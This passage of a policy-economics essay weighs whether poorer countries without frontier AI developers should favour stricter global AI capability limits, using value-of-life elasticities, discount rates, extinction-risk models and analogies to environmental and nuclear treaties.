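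This doesn't mean that humanity should take the one-in-three gamble. Jones's formula uses the same parameter, γ, to determine both how the value of life differs between Malawi and the United States and how much people would gain from being fifty times richer than Americans are now. Nobody has been able to study a population that rich, and those gains could easily follow a different pattern from the one between existing countries. Only the difference between existing countries matters for whether a poor country should accept more risk than a rich one.

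### Which countries would be laxer

In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of a statistical life for 182 countries, as an interim tool for health policy. They started from an American value of $13.4 million, or 156 times income per person, and used an income elasticity of 1. They also tested elasticities of 1.5 for low-income countries and 1.2 for middle-income ones. In low-income countries, the higher elasticity alone cut the average value from $360,000 to about $60,000.

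The next table applies three elasticities to the average incomes behind their estimates, with the United States as the developer state. The last column repeats the earlier estimates of how much of the American growth gain these countries would receive.

| Country group | Income (% of US) | Break-even s, elasticity 1.0 | Break-even s, elasticity 1.2 | Break-even s, elasticity 1.5 | Estimated s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
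| Low-income | 3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Lower-middle-income | 12 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.25–0.8 |
| Upper-middle-income | 28 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.25–0.8 |

A group would want stricter limits than the United States if its estimated pass-through is below the break-even. With an elasticity of 1, all three groups are below it. With 1.2, low-income countries are below it over almost their whole range, and middle-income countries over most of theirs. With 1.5, most of the range for low-income countries is above the break-even, so they would probably want looser limits than the United States, and middle-income countries could want either stricter or looser ones.

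The argument from unequal exposure therefore survives the objection at the elasticities most studies support, but only narrowly for the poorest countries. An elasticity of 1.5 is about the highest they can have without violating Rosen's minimum, and Pega and colleagues chose that value for low-income countries based on a few local studies. They counted only 17 studies from low- and lower-middle-income countries, covering about 22,000 people and only three low-income countries, so a few new surveys in Africa could change the conclusion.

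Using any of these estimates for extinction is also a problem because they come from tiny risks, while Jones's model deals with risks of 1 per cent a year or more. The OECD describes a dispute among economists over how to value large risks. Some expect people to pay less per unit of risk, since they would run out of money. Others argue that a large risk should count for more, because people demand more to accept a danger than they would pay to avoid it.

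The second view seems closer to the question here. A government deciding on a capability limit is asking how much compensation its people would require to bear a danger, and a poor person's budget doesn't limit that amount the way it limits what she can pay to avoid the danger. If poor people's answers are low mainly because they have little to spend, the usual estimates overstate how willing poor countries are to accept risk.

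### Why another model accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate a much lower acceptable risk than Jones. They compare a world that grows safely at 1.75 per cent a year with one in which AI takes over and either growth speeds up or, if the AI's goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies at once. With γ at 1.5, AI-driven growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the highest one-off extinction risk worth accepting is about 0.28 per cent.

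Most of the difference comes from how they value life. They set utility to zero at the level of consumption people need to survive. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level, which makes a year of life worth around 430 years of consumption (v), compared with 6 in Jones. At that rate, an American life would be worth about $700 million. Keeping their growth rates, discount rate and γ but setting v to 6 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

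So the strictness of their result should not carry much weight unless there is a separate reason to value humanity's survival far above the sum of individual lives. One reason they offer is that people may accept a risk of their own death more readily than a risk of extinction, because their children can survive the first but not the second. Jones concedes that in his model the certain death of a tenth of the population is no worse than a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, and that many people would disagree.

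Giving extinction more weight lowers the acceptable risk in every country, but it doesn't necessarily change which country is stricter. If everyone gave extinction ten times its usual weight, v would be ten times higher in both the United States and Malawi, and the break-even pass-through would not change. Even with Growiec and Prettner's figures, a country with a tenth of American consumption would accept more risk than the United States if its pass-through were above 0.31, though both would accept very little.

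### Longer lives as a reason to accept risk

So far, higher consumption has been the only benefit of AI considered. Jones also considers an AI that cures diseases, and this changes his results more than anything except the choice of γ. In this version, a country either adopts AI or does without it for good. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction, and if extinction happens, it happens immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, or becomes infinite at once in what Jones calls a singularity. He asks how the acceptable risk changes if AI also halves the death rate.

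| γ | 10% growth only | 10% growth and half the deaths | Singularity only | Singularity and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, the calculation is short enough to follow by hand. Let r be the discount rate minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1 per cent, and m the death rate. Welfare per person is then

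7/(r + m) − 1/(r + m + g).

Welfare comes to 325 without AI, 342 with faster growth, and 458 with faster growth and half the deaths. People should accept a one-off risk as long as the chance of survival multiplied by welfare with AI is at least 325, so the highest acceptable risks are the 4.9 and 29 per cent in the table. If AI halved the death rate but did not speed up growth, the highest acceptable risk would still be 26 per cent.

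Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life does not lose value in the same way. A lower death rate also offsets extinction risk directly, since both are chances of dying. (These results depend heavily on the discount rate, because most of the extra years lie far in the future.)

Income also makes less difference to the accepted risk when AI improves health. With γ = 2, if AI only speeds up growth, a country with half of American consumption accepts a risk of 10 per cent, about twice the American figure. If AI halves deaths in both countries, the poorer country accepts 33 per cent and the United States 29 per cent.

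### Countries where many deaths are preventable

A country with more disease has more to gain from the same medical progress. Take a country like the United States in Jones's model, except that 1.6 per cent of its people die each year. If AI halved that rate, the acceptable risk would be 35 per cent rather than 29 per cent. On this reasoning, Malawi should accept more risk from powerful AI than Norway, which has fewer early deaths left to prevent.

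Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the same idea further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing and disease. Counting only people who are alive now, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date even earlier, which suggests that the poorest countries should want superintelligence soonest.

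Age complicates this, since poor countries tend to be young. Suppose a typical Kenyan has 50 years left to live, a typical Japanese person has 35, and successful AI would give each of them another 50. If only years of life count, the Kenyan should accept an immediate risk of death of up to 50 per cent and the Japanese person up to 59 per cent, because the Kenyan has more years to lose. A young population can therefore lower the risk a country should accept, even where a high death rate raises it.

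Known measures could also prevent many early deaths in poor countries. Pega and colleagues cite a WHO estimate that expanding just five environmental and climate measures would prevent almost two million deaths a year. Only the additional deaths that AI would prevent count as a reason to accept its risks. In the example with a death rate of 1.6 per cent, suppose that existing measures would lower the rate to 1.2 per cent without AI, and that AI would lower it further to 0.8 per cent. The acceptable risk then falls from 35 to 23 per cent. A government that expected no other help with clean water or vaccines would have more reason to accept the risks of AI.

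Medical gains from AI may also only partly reach poorer countries. A drug designed in Boston saves few lives in Malawi if clinics there cannot buy it. If AI cut the death rate in the same country only from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent, and existing measures did nothing, the acceptable risk would be 20 per cent, well below the 29 per cent for the United States.

AI's potential health benefits weaken the case for limits on some capabilities more than others. A cap on models that can break into computer networks would probably delay few medicines. But a cap on models that can design dangerous pathogens might also delay vaccines, which draw on much of the same knowledge, and the delay would do the most harm in countries with the most infectious disease.

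## How discounting and timing change the answer

A developer state starts to gain from a new AI model as soon as its companies sell it, while other countries may wait years for much of their share. A catastrophe could come next year or in 2060. A government compares gains and harms in different years by using a *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which it gives later ones less weight. At 5 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives ten years late keeps 61 per cent of its value.

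Discounting gives less weight to later effects, so it favours a stricter capability limit if a country's benefits from AI come after the harms, and a laxer one if the harms come after the benefits. If both come in the same year, the discount rate doesn't affect the preferred limit, because it reduces both by the same proportion.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists often set the rate with the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

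r = ρ + γg.

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, γ is risk aversion, and ρ is *pure time preference*, the lower weight people give to well-being just because it comes later. If Indians will be twice as rich in twelve years, an extra $100 will help them less then than it would now, so it should count for less even if nobody is impatient.

If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, a country growing at 2 per cent a year has a discount rate of 3 per cent, and one growing at 6 per cent has a rate of 7 per cent. With γ at 2, the rates are 5 and 13 per cent. Poorer countries that are catching up therefore tend to have higher rates than rich ones. Poverty alone doesn't raise the rate. Income per person in Malawi has hardly grown in recent years, so its rate under the rule is lower than that of the United States.

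### When benefits and harms come in different years

In an invented example, two countries each have equal shares of the world's benefit and harm. If timing didn't matter, both would choose a limit of 1 in the two-bloc model. But the developer state gets its benefits at once, while the other country waits ten years for its own. A catastrophe would hit both in the same year.

| Year of the catastrophe | Developer state, 5% rate | Late country, 5% rate | Late country, 8% rate |
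|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

If both countries discount at 5 per cent, a more distant catastrophe leads both to set looser limits, but the late country's limit stays at 61 per cent of the developer state's. Slow diffusion makes the late country stricter regardless of when the catastrophe comes.

If the non-developer state discounts at 8 per cent, it favours stricter limits than the developer state when the danger is less than about 27 years away, and laxer limits when the danger is further off. If benefits reached it only one year late, that threshold would fall to about three years. So if the non-developer state should discount faster, the argument from unequal exposure weakens, and can reverse, as the danger becomes more distant and benefits spread more quickly.

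### Fast growth and future deaths

The right discount rate depends on whether a government would lose a fixed sum or a percentage of income. The figures in the table treat benefits and harms as fixed sums of money, but a 10 per cent raise is a larger sum in a richer future. Under the Ramsey rule, a government should discount a given *percentage* gain in income at ρ + (γ − 1)g. When γ is 1, the growth term g drops out and the discount rate is ρ, the rate of impatience.

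The discount rate for deaths differs even more from the rate for fixed sums. Someone who dies in a richer future loses a better life, and the utility of a year of life grows at rate g/v, where v is the value of a year of life. The discount rate for deaths is therefore ρ − g/v. In the United States, with 2 per cent growth and v at 6, that is about 0.7 per cent. In a country with a tenth of American consumption and 6 per cent growth, v is about 3.7 and the rate is slightly negative, so a death in the near future counts for a little more than one today.

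Many people would object to valuing richer people's lives more, and a government that valued all lives equally would discount deaths at ρ alone. Either way, fast growth is a reason to care less about a fixed amount of future property damage, but not about people who would die in 2060. A poorer country should be laxer about deadly catastrophes in the distant future only if its people are more impatient.

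### The risk worth taking for unlimited consumption

Jones's singularity case, in which AI brings unlimited consumption unless it kills everyone, also shows what ordinary growth does to the answer. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, Jones derives the highest risk worth taking as

1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/R).

Here g₀ is growth without AI, and R is an effective discount rate, equal to pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Unlike the Ramsey rate, R leaves out growth. The formula accounts for growth separately, so using the Ramsey rate for R would count it twice.

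With γ = 2 and v = 6, unlimited consumption raises a year's utility only from 6 to 7, so people who cared only about the present would accept a risk of up to one in seven, or 14.3 per cent. People who also care about the future have less to gain from the gamble, because ordinary growth would bring them closer to 7 over time.

| Growth without AI | Effective discount rate | Highest acceptable risk |
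|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 7.1% |
| 2% | 4% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 2% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 4% | 6.3% |

In the first row, the average utility of a year without AI, after discounting, is 6.5. Giving that up for a chance at 7 is worthwhile only if the probability of survival is at least 6.5/7, so the highest acceptable risk is 7.1 per cent. A higher discount rate raises the acceptable risk because people give less weight to the better years that ordinary growth would bring. Faster ordinary growth lowers the acceptable risk because a country that is already catching up has more to lose.

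Faster growth lowers the risk a country would accept, which offsets much of the objection that poor countries should accept more risk. A country with half of American consumption and the same 2 per cent growth would accept a risk of 14.3 per cent, twice the American figure. If it grew at 5 per cent, it would accept only 8.2 per cent.

Population growth has a similar effect, because births lower R. With ρ at 3 per cent, R is 2 per cent if a country's population grows by 1 per cent a year. If the population grew by 2 per cent a year, R would be 1 per cent and the acceptable risk would fall from 7.1 to 4.8 per cent. If it shrank by 1 per cent a year, the acceptable risk would be 9.5 per cent. Judged by population growth alone, Kenya should be more careful than Japan, but only if its government gives weight to Kenyans who are not yet born.

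### When AI would also lengthen lives

If AI only raises consumption, more patient people accept less risk. The acceptable risk approaches zero as R does, because people would be risking an endless future for a limited gain. Jones finds that patience has the opposite effect if AI also halves the death rate. The table compares his results for unlimited consumption at the usual discount rate and at a lower one.

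| γ | Usual discounting, consumption only | Usual discounting, half the deaths | Low discounting, consumption only | Low discounting, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

In the low-discounting case, the effective discount rate without AI is 0.55 per cent a year. Halving the death rate lowers it by half a percentage point, to 0.05 per cent. The total weight of all future years is one divided by this rate, so it rises from about 180 to 2,000. A patient society will accept almost any risk for an increase that large.

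Part of this comes from assuming that the birth rate stays the same, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones checks the result in a simpler model where a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. In that model, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent, which is well below 91 per cent but still very high. Both figures give the same weight to people alive now as to people who have yet to be born or who would exist only because others lived longer.

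Delays in medical gains matter mainly to impatient countries. Suppose γ is 2 and AI halves the death rate without speeding up growth. At Jones's usual discount rate, getting the treatments 20 years late lowers the acceptable risk from 26 to 19 per cent. At his low discount rate, the same delay lowers it only from 91 to 90 per cent. A patient government in Malawi that expected the treatments 20 years late would therefore have almost as much reason to gamble on AI as one that expected them at once.

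### Immediate and distant extinction

Discounting has a much larger effect on the risk a country should accept if the danger comes later. In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Growiec and Prettner calculate acceptable risks for several discount rates. The next table uses their results for γ = 1.5 and AI-driven growth of 30 per cent a year. The last column is for a yearly risk that rises with consumption up to a ceiling.

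| Discount rate | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Highest acceptable immediate risk | Highest acceptable ceiling on yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,567 years | 0.08% | 0.00016% |
| 1% | 613 years | 0.22% | 0.0022% |
| 3% | 196 years | 0.28% | 0.0088% |
| 5% | 118 years | 0.28% | 0.015% |

All of these acceptable risks are low because a year of life in the model is worth hundreds of years of consumption, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the levels. Raising the discount rate from 0.2 to 5 per cent multiplies the acceptable immediate risk by about three and a half, but the acceptable long-run risk by more than 90.

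The dates and the immediate risks measure nearly the same thing. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, everything after year 196 has about 0.28 per cent of the future's total weight, so being certain to lose everything after that year is about as bad as a 0.28 per cent chance of losing everything now.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk, because it gives more weight to the wealth that AI would bring later. Their figures support this when γ is 1, where the acceptable risk rises from 34 per cent at a 5 per cent discount rate to 88 per cent at 0.2 per cent. But when γ is 1.5, their preferred value, their table shows the acceptable risk falling as patience rises. At that value, extra wealth soon adds very little to well-being, so patient people care mostly about surviving.

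### Whether late adopters gain by waiting

A limit may only postpone a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study when an economy should switch to a fast-improving technology that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries will be unable to stop using it. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that chatbots harmed learning.

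In the model, people start with some belief that a disaster will happen, and each year without one makes them more confident that none will. The best course is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first, beginning in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up later.

In a numerical example in their 2023 draft, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a discount rate of 4 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. They also assumed that half of the industries using the technology would be unable to switch back. If the technology grew at 2.6 per cent a year rather than the usual 2, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grew at 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also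 brings the growth rate closer to the discount rate, so a short wait gives up little of the technology's total value. Greater impatience speeds adoption, and a discount rate of 6 per cent would shorten the 40-year path by about 12 years.

The model has only one economy, but it suggests why a country might benefit from adopting AI late. The estimated probability of a disaster falls from 20 to about 13 per cent after ten years without one. A country that started then would have learned from the developer state's experience without taking the early risk itself. For example, if AI tutors harmed American pupils, Malawi could keep them out of its schools.

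Waiting to adopt a technology protects a country only from harms that stay where people use it. If an engineered virus escaped from a laboratory in California, late adoption wouldn't protect Malawi, and Malawi would also have given up the early benefits. Waiting is therefore a substitute for a worldwide limit only when the harm is local. In that case, a late adopter might even prefer that the developer state go ahead and make the mistakes first.

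Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans instead argues that some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess until people use AI in real markets, so slowing research and adoption would also slow the learning. His argument is weaker if a rollout is irreversible, because people could then learn of a harm too late to undo it. Gans (2024) also cites evidence that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after an extension of product liability became possible. If AI companies reacted in the same way, even the prospect of a limit could delay benefits.

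Gans's argument is persuasive about jobs but much less so about extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Delaying systems that could cause extinction is useful if researchers can make them safer in the meantime, and Jones notes that it may be best to wait until they have. In his model of unlimited consumption, with γ = 2, an effective discount rate of 2 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of extinction, a three-year wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 4.5 per cent. The risk would have to fall to 3.9 per cent if the discount rate were 4 per cent, or to 3.1 per cent if the discount rate stayed at 2 per cent but AI would also halve the death rate. Short delays are therefore worthwhile with only a modest gain in safety, but the gain must be somewhat larger in countries that discount the future more heavily or have many preventable deaths.

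### What present citizens alone would justify

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes than they do now, even if they count only their present citizens. They reject appealing to future generations as a basis for democratic policy because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and most voters would not accept those sacrifices.

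Shulman and Thornley base their estimate of the danger on the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population of nine billion or fewer. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

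AI accounts for about 0.6 percentage points of that risk. If a worldwide capability limit reduced the AI risk by a tenth for ten years, it would save about one person in 1,700. Pega and colleagues valued an American life at 156 times yearly income per person, so present Americans should accept the limit if it costs them less than about 0.9 per cent of their income each year. In low-income countries, the threshold is also 0.9 per cent if the value of life rises in proportion to income, but about 0.15 per cent if it rises much faster, with an elasticity of 1.5. If the limit cost Americans 0.9 per cent of their income, a low-income country that gets a tenth of the American growth gain would lose only 0.09 per cent. That is below both thresholds, so the limit would be worthwhile for its present citizens.

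The discount rate hardly affects this result, because the costs and the lives saved fall in the same ten years. Ord's estimate of the AI risk matters much more. If it were 1 per cent a century instead of 10, each threshold would be about a tenth as high.

By the same reasoning, a small country has little incentive to spend money on its own. If Kenya paid for research that made AI safer for everyone, more than 99 per cent of the people who benefited would live elsewhere. Under a worldwide limit, Kenya would bear only its share of the cost and would be protected by everyone else's restraint.

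### Elections and debt

Governments often discount the future at a higher rate than their citizens should. A president who expects to lose office within a few years and cares mainly about what happens before then might in effect discount at 20 per cent a year. A benefit or harm ten years away would then count for only 16 per cent as much as the same benefit or harm today.

Giving less weight to what happens after the next election makes developer states prefer looser limits if investment, jobs and tax revenue come before the election and the danger comes after it. For a non-developer state, both the benefits and the harms may come after the election. Its preferred limit then changes little, but its government has much less reason to spend money or diplomatic effort on getting that limit adopted.

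Heavy debt can make a government impatient too. Kenya paid roughly 10 per cent a year to borrow dollars in early 2024, and at that rate $100 in ten years is worth about $39 today. An indebted finance ministry may want quick revenue from a data centre even if a slower, safer path would be better for the country. Some of this impatience is reasonable, because waiting for money is expensive for a country that borrows at 10 per cent. But part of the interest compensates lenders for the chance of default, so the rate overstates what the country expects to pay. A high borrowing rate also doesn't justify valuing Kenyan lives less in ten years than today.

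Growiec and Prettner note that discount rates can reflect short-sightedness as well as considered preferences, so a government's habits are a poor guide to what its people should want. They add that a few political leaders or company heads will probably decide whether to deploy the most powerful systems. If those people fear extinction less than most, they could take a risk the public would refuse, even if everyone discounted the future at the same rate.

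## How exposure turns into a government's position

A government may not ask for a capability limit even when one would benefit its country. Ministers may not know about the danger, may listen to an industry that would lose money, or may depend on an ally that opposes the limit. The best evidence on how often governments take the position their country's exposure suggests comes from political scientists' comparisons of predicted and actual positions on environmental treaties.

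### Pushers and draggers

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, argued that how strict a treaty a state will support depends largely on its *ecological vulnerability*, meaning how badly the pollution harms it, and its *abatement cost*, meaning what it would have to spend to reduce the pollution. They rate each as high or low, which gives four groups of states.

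| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers demand strict rules and draggers resist them. Bystanders could easily afford strict rules but have little reason to want them. Intermediates want the protection of strict rules but find it expensive. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta express costs as a share of national income to compare countries of different sizes.

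The argument from unequal exposure has the same structure. A state's share of the harm from AI corresponds to its vulnerability to pollution, and the gains it would give up under a limit correspond to its abatement cost. If the theory predicts governments' positions on pollution well, that is some reason to expect them to follow their interests on AI too.

### Ozone and acid rain

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the theory on two treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone layer. Thinner ozone lets in more ultraviolet light, so they measured vulnerability by skin cancer rates.

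The predictions for ozone were mostly right, except that West Germany should have been a dragger and the United States an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) attributes part of the shift towards stricter rules to falling costs. Once chemical companies expected to have substitutes for CFCs, governments accepted tougher targets, and some wanted strict rules because their own companies hoped to sell the substitutes.

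The theory did worse on acid rain. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its members to cut sulphur emissions, or the amount that drifted abroad, by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. The pushers behaved as expected, but countries in all three other groups mostly did little. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also had to rely on ecosystem data from 1991 to judge how vulnerable countries had been in 1985.

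A government's position can depend on one person. Britain's Department of the Environment was willing to sign the Helsinki Protocol, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. If the department had won the argument, Britain would have signed, even though its exposure and costs would have been the same.

West Germany went from opposing sulphur cuts to promoting them. In the 1970s it was one of the most determined opponents and ignored Scandinavian appeals for help. Sprinz and Wahl's *Reversing Course* traces the change to fear for German forests. Soil scientists published evidence in 1979 that sulphur was killing trees, *Der Spiegel* magazine ran an influential series on dying forests in November 1981, and a government report in 1982 found damage to 7.7 per cent of the forest area. The Green Party was also starting to win seats. By March 1984 West Germany had joined a group of countries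 promising to cut sulphur by 30 per cent, and it spent the next decade pressing others to go further.

Nobody had conclusive proof that air pollution was to blame, and later research found several causes, but it was enough that Germans had come to believe they were vulnerable. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept this in their later article, writing that vulnerability alone may not produce a response and that decision-makers act on the risk they perceive. This seriously complicates the case of AI, since most governments have never tried to measure their exposure to a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

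### How well the theory predicts climate positions

Climate change is a harder test because almost every country takes part and the costs are much larger. In 1995 Ian Rowlands used the theory to predict how 24 countries would respond, sorting them into active supporters, opponents and passive states. He was right about 11. Guessing at random among the three groups would have got about eight right, so this is weak support for the theory.

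Schuster's undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (2018), repeated the exercise for the 2015 agreement. The theory predicted countries' exact positions about a third of the time and their approximate positions about two-thirds of the time. With four categories, guessing would be exactly right about a quarter of the time.

Vulnerability seems to predict what governments ask of others better than what they do themselves. *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations* (2014) examined the positions of all participating governments around the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, using records of the talks and interviews with negotiators. A country's vulnerability was among the best predictors of its position, along with its power and whether it was a democracy. But a 2012 study by Tubi and colleagues, cited by Schuster,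 found that vulnerability did not reliably predict countries' own policies for cutting emissions.

These findings are compatible. A low-lying country that emits very little can demand deep emissions cuts from China and the United States while making none itself, because its own cuts would hardly change the sea level. The same reasoning could explain Japan's and India's light domestic rules on AI.

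Political leaders also influence a government's position. In the 1990s Yasuko Kawashima interviewed experts on climate policy in five industrialised countries. The Americans stressed the cost of cutting emissions and the others worried about damage from climate change, as the theory predicts. However, in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of the cost or the scientific evidence about damage.

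### Where non-developer states fall in the grid

A country's place in the grid for AI depends on what a worldwide capability limit would cost it. Suppose a limit would leave developer states 10 per cent poorer in some future year than they would otherwise have been. The cost to any other country, as a share of its income, would then be 10 per cent multiplied by its pass-through. The next table uses the pass-through ranges estimated earlier.

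| Type of state | Cost if AI spreads badly (% of income) | Cost if AI spreads well (% of income) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer states | 10 | 10 |
| Rich non-developer states | 5 | 10 |
| Middle-income non-developer states | 2.5 | 8 |
| Low-income states | 1 | 5 |

If AI spreads poorly to low- and middle-income countries, they would give up little under a capability limit. Those highly exposed to a catastrophe would then be pushers, as the argument from unequal exposure predicts. If AI spreads well, the same countries would be intermediates. An Indian government, for example, would want protection from an engineered pandemic just as much, but would have to give up 8 per cent of national income to get it.

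Sprinz and Vaahtoranta compare countries with one another, so by their method India might still count as a low-cost country in the second case, because the world average would be about 8.4 per cent. This seems like a flaw in the method, since an Indian finance minister deciding whether to support the limit would look at India's 8 per cent loss and take little comfort from the Americans losing 10. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also warn that the groups become less reliable when countries hardly differ. If the danger is extinction, countries don't differ in vulnerability, because everyone would be equally exposed, so the grid can distinguish them by almost nothing except what the limit would cost each one.

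Developer states are not necessarily draggers. If the main danger is loss of control, the United States is highly vulnerable and a limit would be expensive for it, which makes it an intermediate like Singapore. It becomes a dragger if its government expects to win a race for superintelligence and thinks the harm would fall on others. A limit would also be expensive for Taiwan, which would sell fewer chips. A country with few computers could be a bystander on cyberattacks and a pusher on pandemics.

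Substitutes for CFCs made the ozone treaty cheaper over time. A limit on AI would probably become more expensive as hospitals and firms came to rely on better models, unless researchers found ways to remove the dangerous abilities and keep the rest. If so, non-developer states are most likely to push for strict limits early, before AI has spread to them.

Sweden and West Germany emitted sulphur themselves, so they could cut their own emissions first and then press others to follow. Malawi, by contrast, has no frontier developer to restrain. It can sign a strict treaty with almost no administrative work, but signing would not change any of the world's frontier models.

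### Small islands and the 1.5°C goal

Small island states are the closest parallel to countries without frontier developers. They produce less than 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, and rising seas threaten to destroy some of them. Tuvalu's land averages about two metres above sea level.

Small island states took a position on climate change that matched their exposure to it. The Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group of about 40 island and low-lying coastal countries, began calling for a limit of 1.5°C on global warming in 2008, when most large economies were discussing 2°C. The Copenhagen summit adopted 2°C the following year and promised only to consider the lower figure. The alliance kept pressing, and more than 100 countries came to support it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 committed its members to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to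 1.5°C.

Many of these islands depend on tourists who arrive by plane and on imported diesel for electricity, so strict climate policy had an economic cost for them. They pushed for it anyway because they feared losing their territory. This suggests that a government will accept a substantial cost when it believes the country's survival is at stake.

The cost of limiting a risk can still outweigh a country's high exposure to it. Saudi Arabia is one of the hottest inhabited places on Earth, but its government depends on oil. At the UN climate talks in 2018, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to let the conference "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. The United Arab Emirates could be in a similar position on AI, because it has invested heavily in data centres and its population is as vulnerable to a pandemic as any other.

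The islands also had advantages that a country worried about AI would lack. Their people could see the water rising, and the UN's climate science panel had spent decades estimating how much further it would rise at each level of warming. The climate talks worked by consensus, which gave even very small states some power to hold up a deal. But adopting the goal did not make larger countries cut emissions fast enough, and 2024 was the first calendar year to average more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level.

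### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The nuclear ban treaty is the clearest case of exposed states refusing a strict limit. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to possess, use or threaten to use such weapons. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, as did Japan, South Korea, Australia and every NATO member without nuclear weapons except the Netherlands, which took part and cast the only vote against. None of these countries has joined since.

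All of them would suffer in a nuclear war. Several host American bases that an enemy would probably strike early, and Japan is the only country that has suffered a nuclear attack. They have no warheads to dismantle, so joining would cost them little money. They should have been pushers by Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's original measure of cost.

They stayed out because the United States has promised to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons, and their governments believe this promise deters attack. One can reconcile the theory with their refusal by counting the loss of American protection as a disadvantage of joining. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can always attribute a government's refusal to some disadvantage that nobody had thought to measure. In a fair test, researchers would list the disadvantages before looking at governments' positions.

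An alliance with a nuclear-armed state doesn't by itself keep a government from joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Philippines, which has a defence pact with the United States, ratified it in 2021. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested hundreds of bombs, joined in 2019 although it belongs to a military alliance led by Russia. Neither relies on its ally's nuclear weapons as openly as Japan or Poland does.

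A state's position on AI limits could depend on whose systems it expects to protect it. Australia, Japan and Poland may come to depend on American models for cyber defence and military planning, and they would then see a worldwide limit as a limit on their own security. Such governments might oppose strict limits even if they got very little of the economic gain. Malawi and Peru have no comparable security guarantee to lose. Unequal exposure should therefore be a better guide to the positions of non-aligned countries than to those of close American or Chinese allies.

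### Surveys of the public

If citizens of non-developer states wanted stricter limits, their governments would have an extra reason to ask for them. Surveys show plenty of concern about AI, but the most worried countries are not the ones the argument predicts.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *Concern and excitement about AI*, 2025). About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16 per cent were in South Korea. In June 2026, Pew found that 52 per cent of 3,488 American adults were still more concerned than excited,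 and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

Pew did not survey China, but in a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The two developer states were near opposite ends of the scale, with most non-developer states in between.

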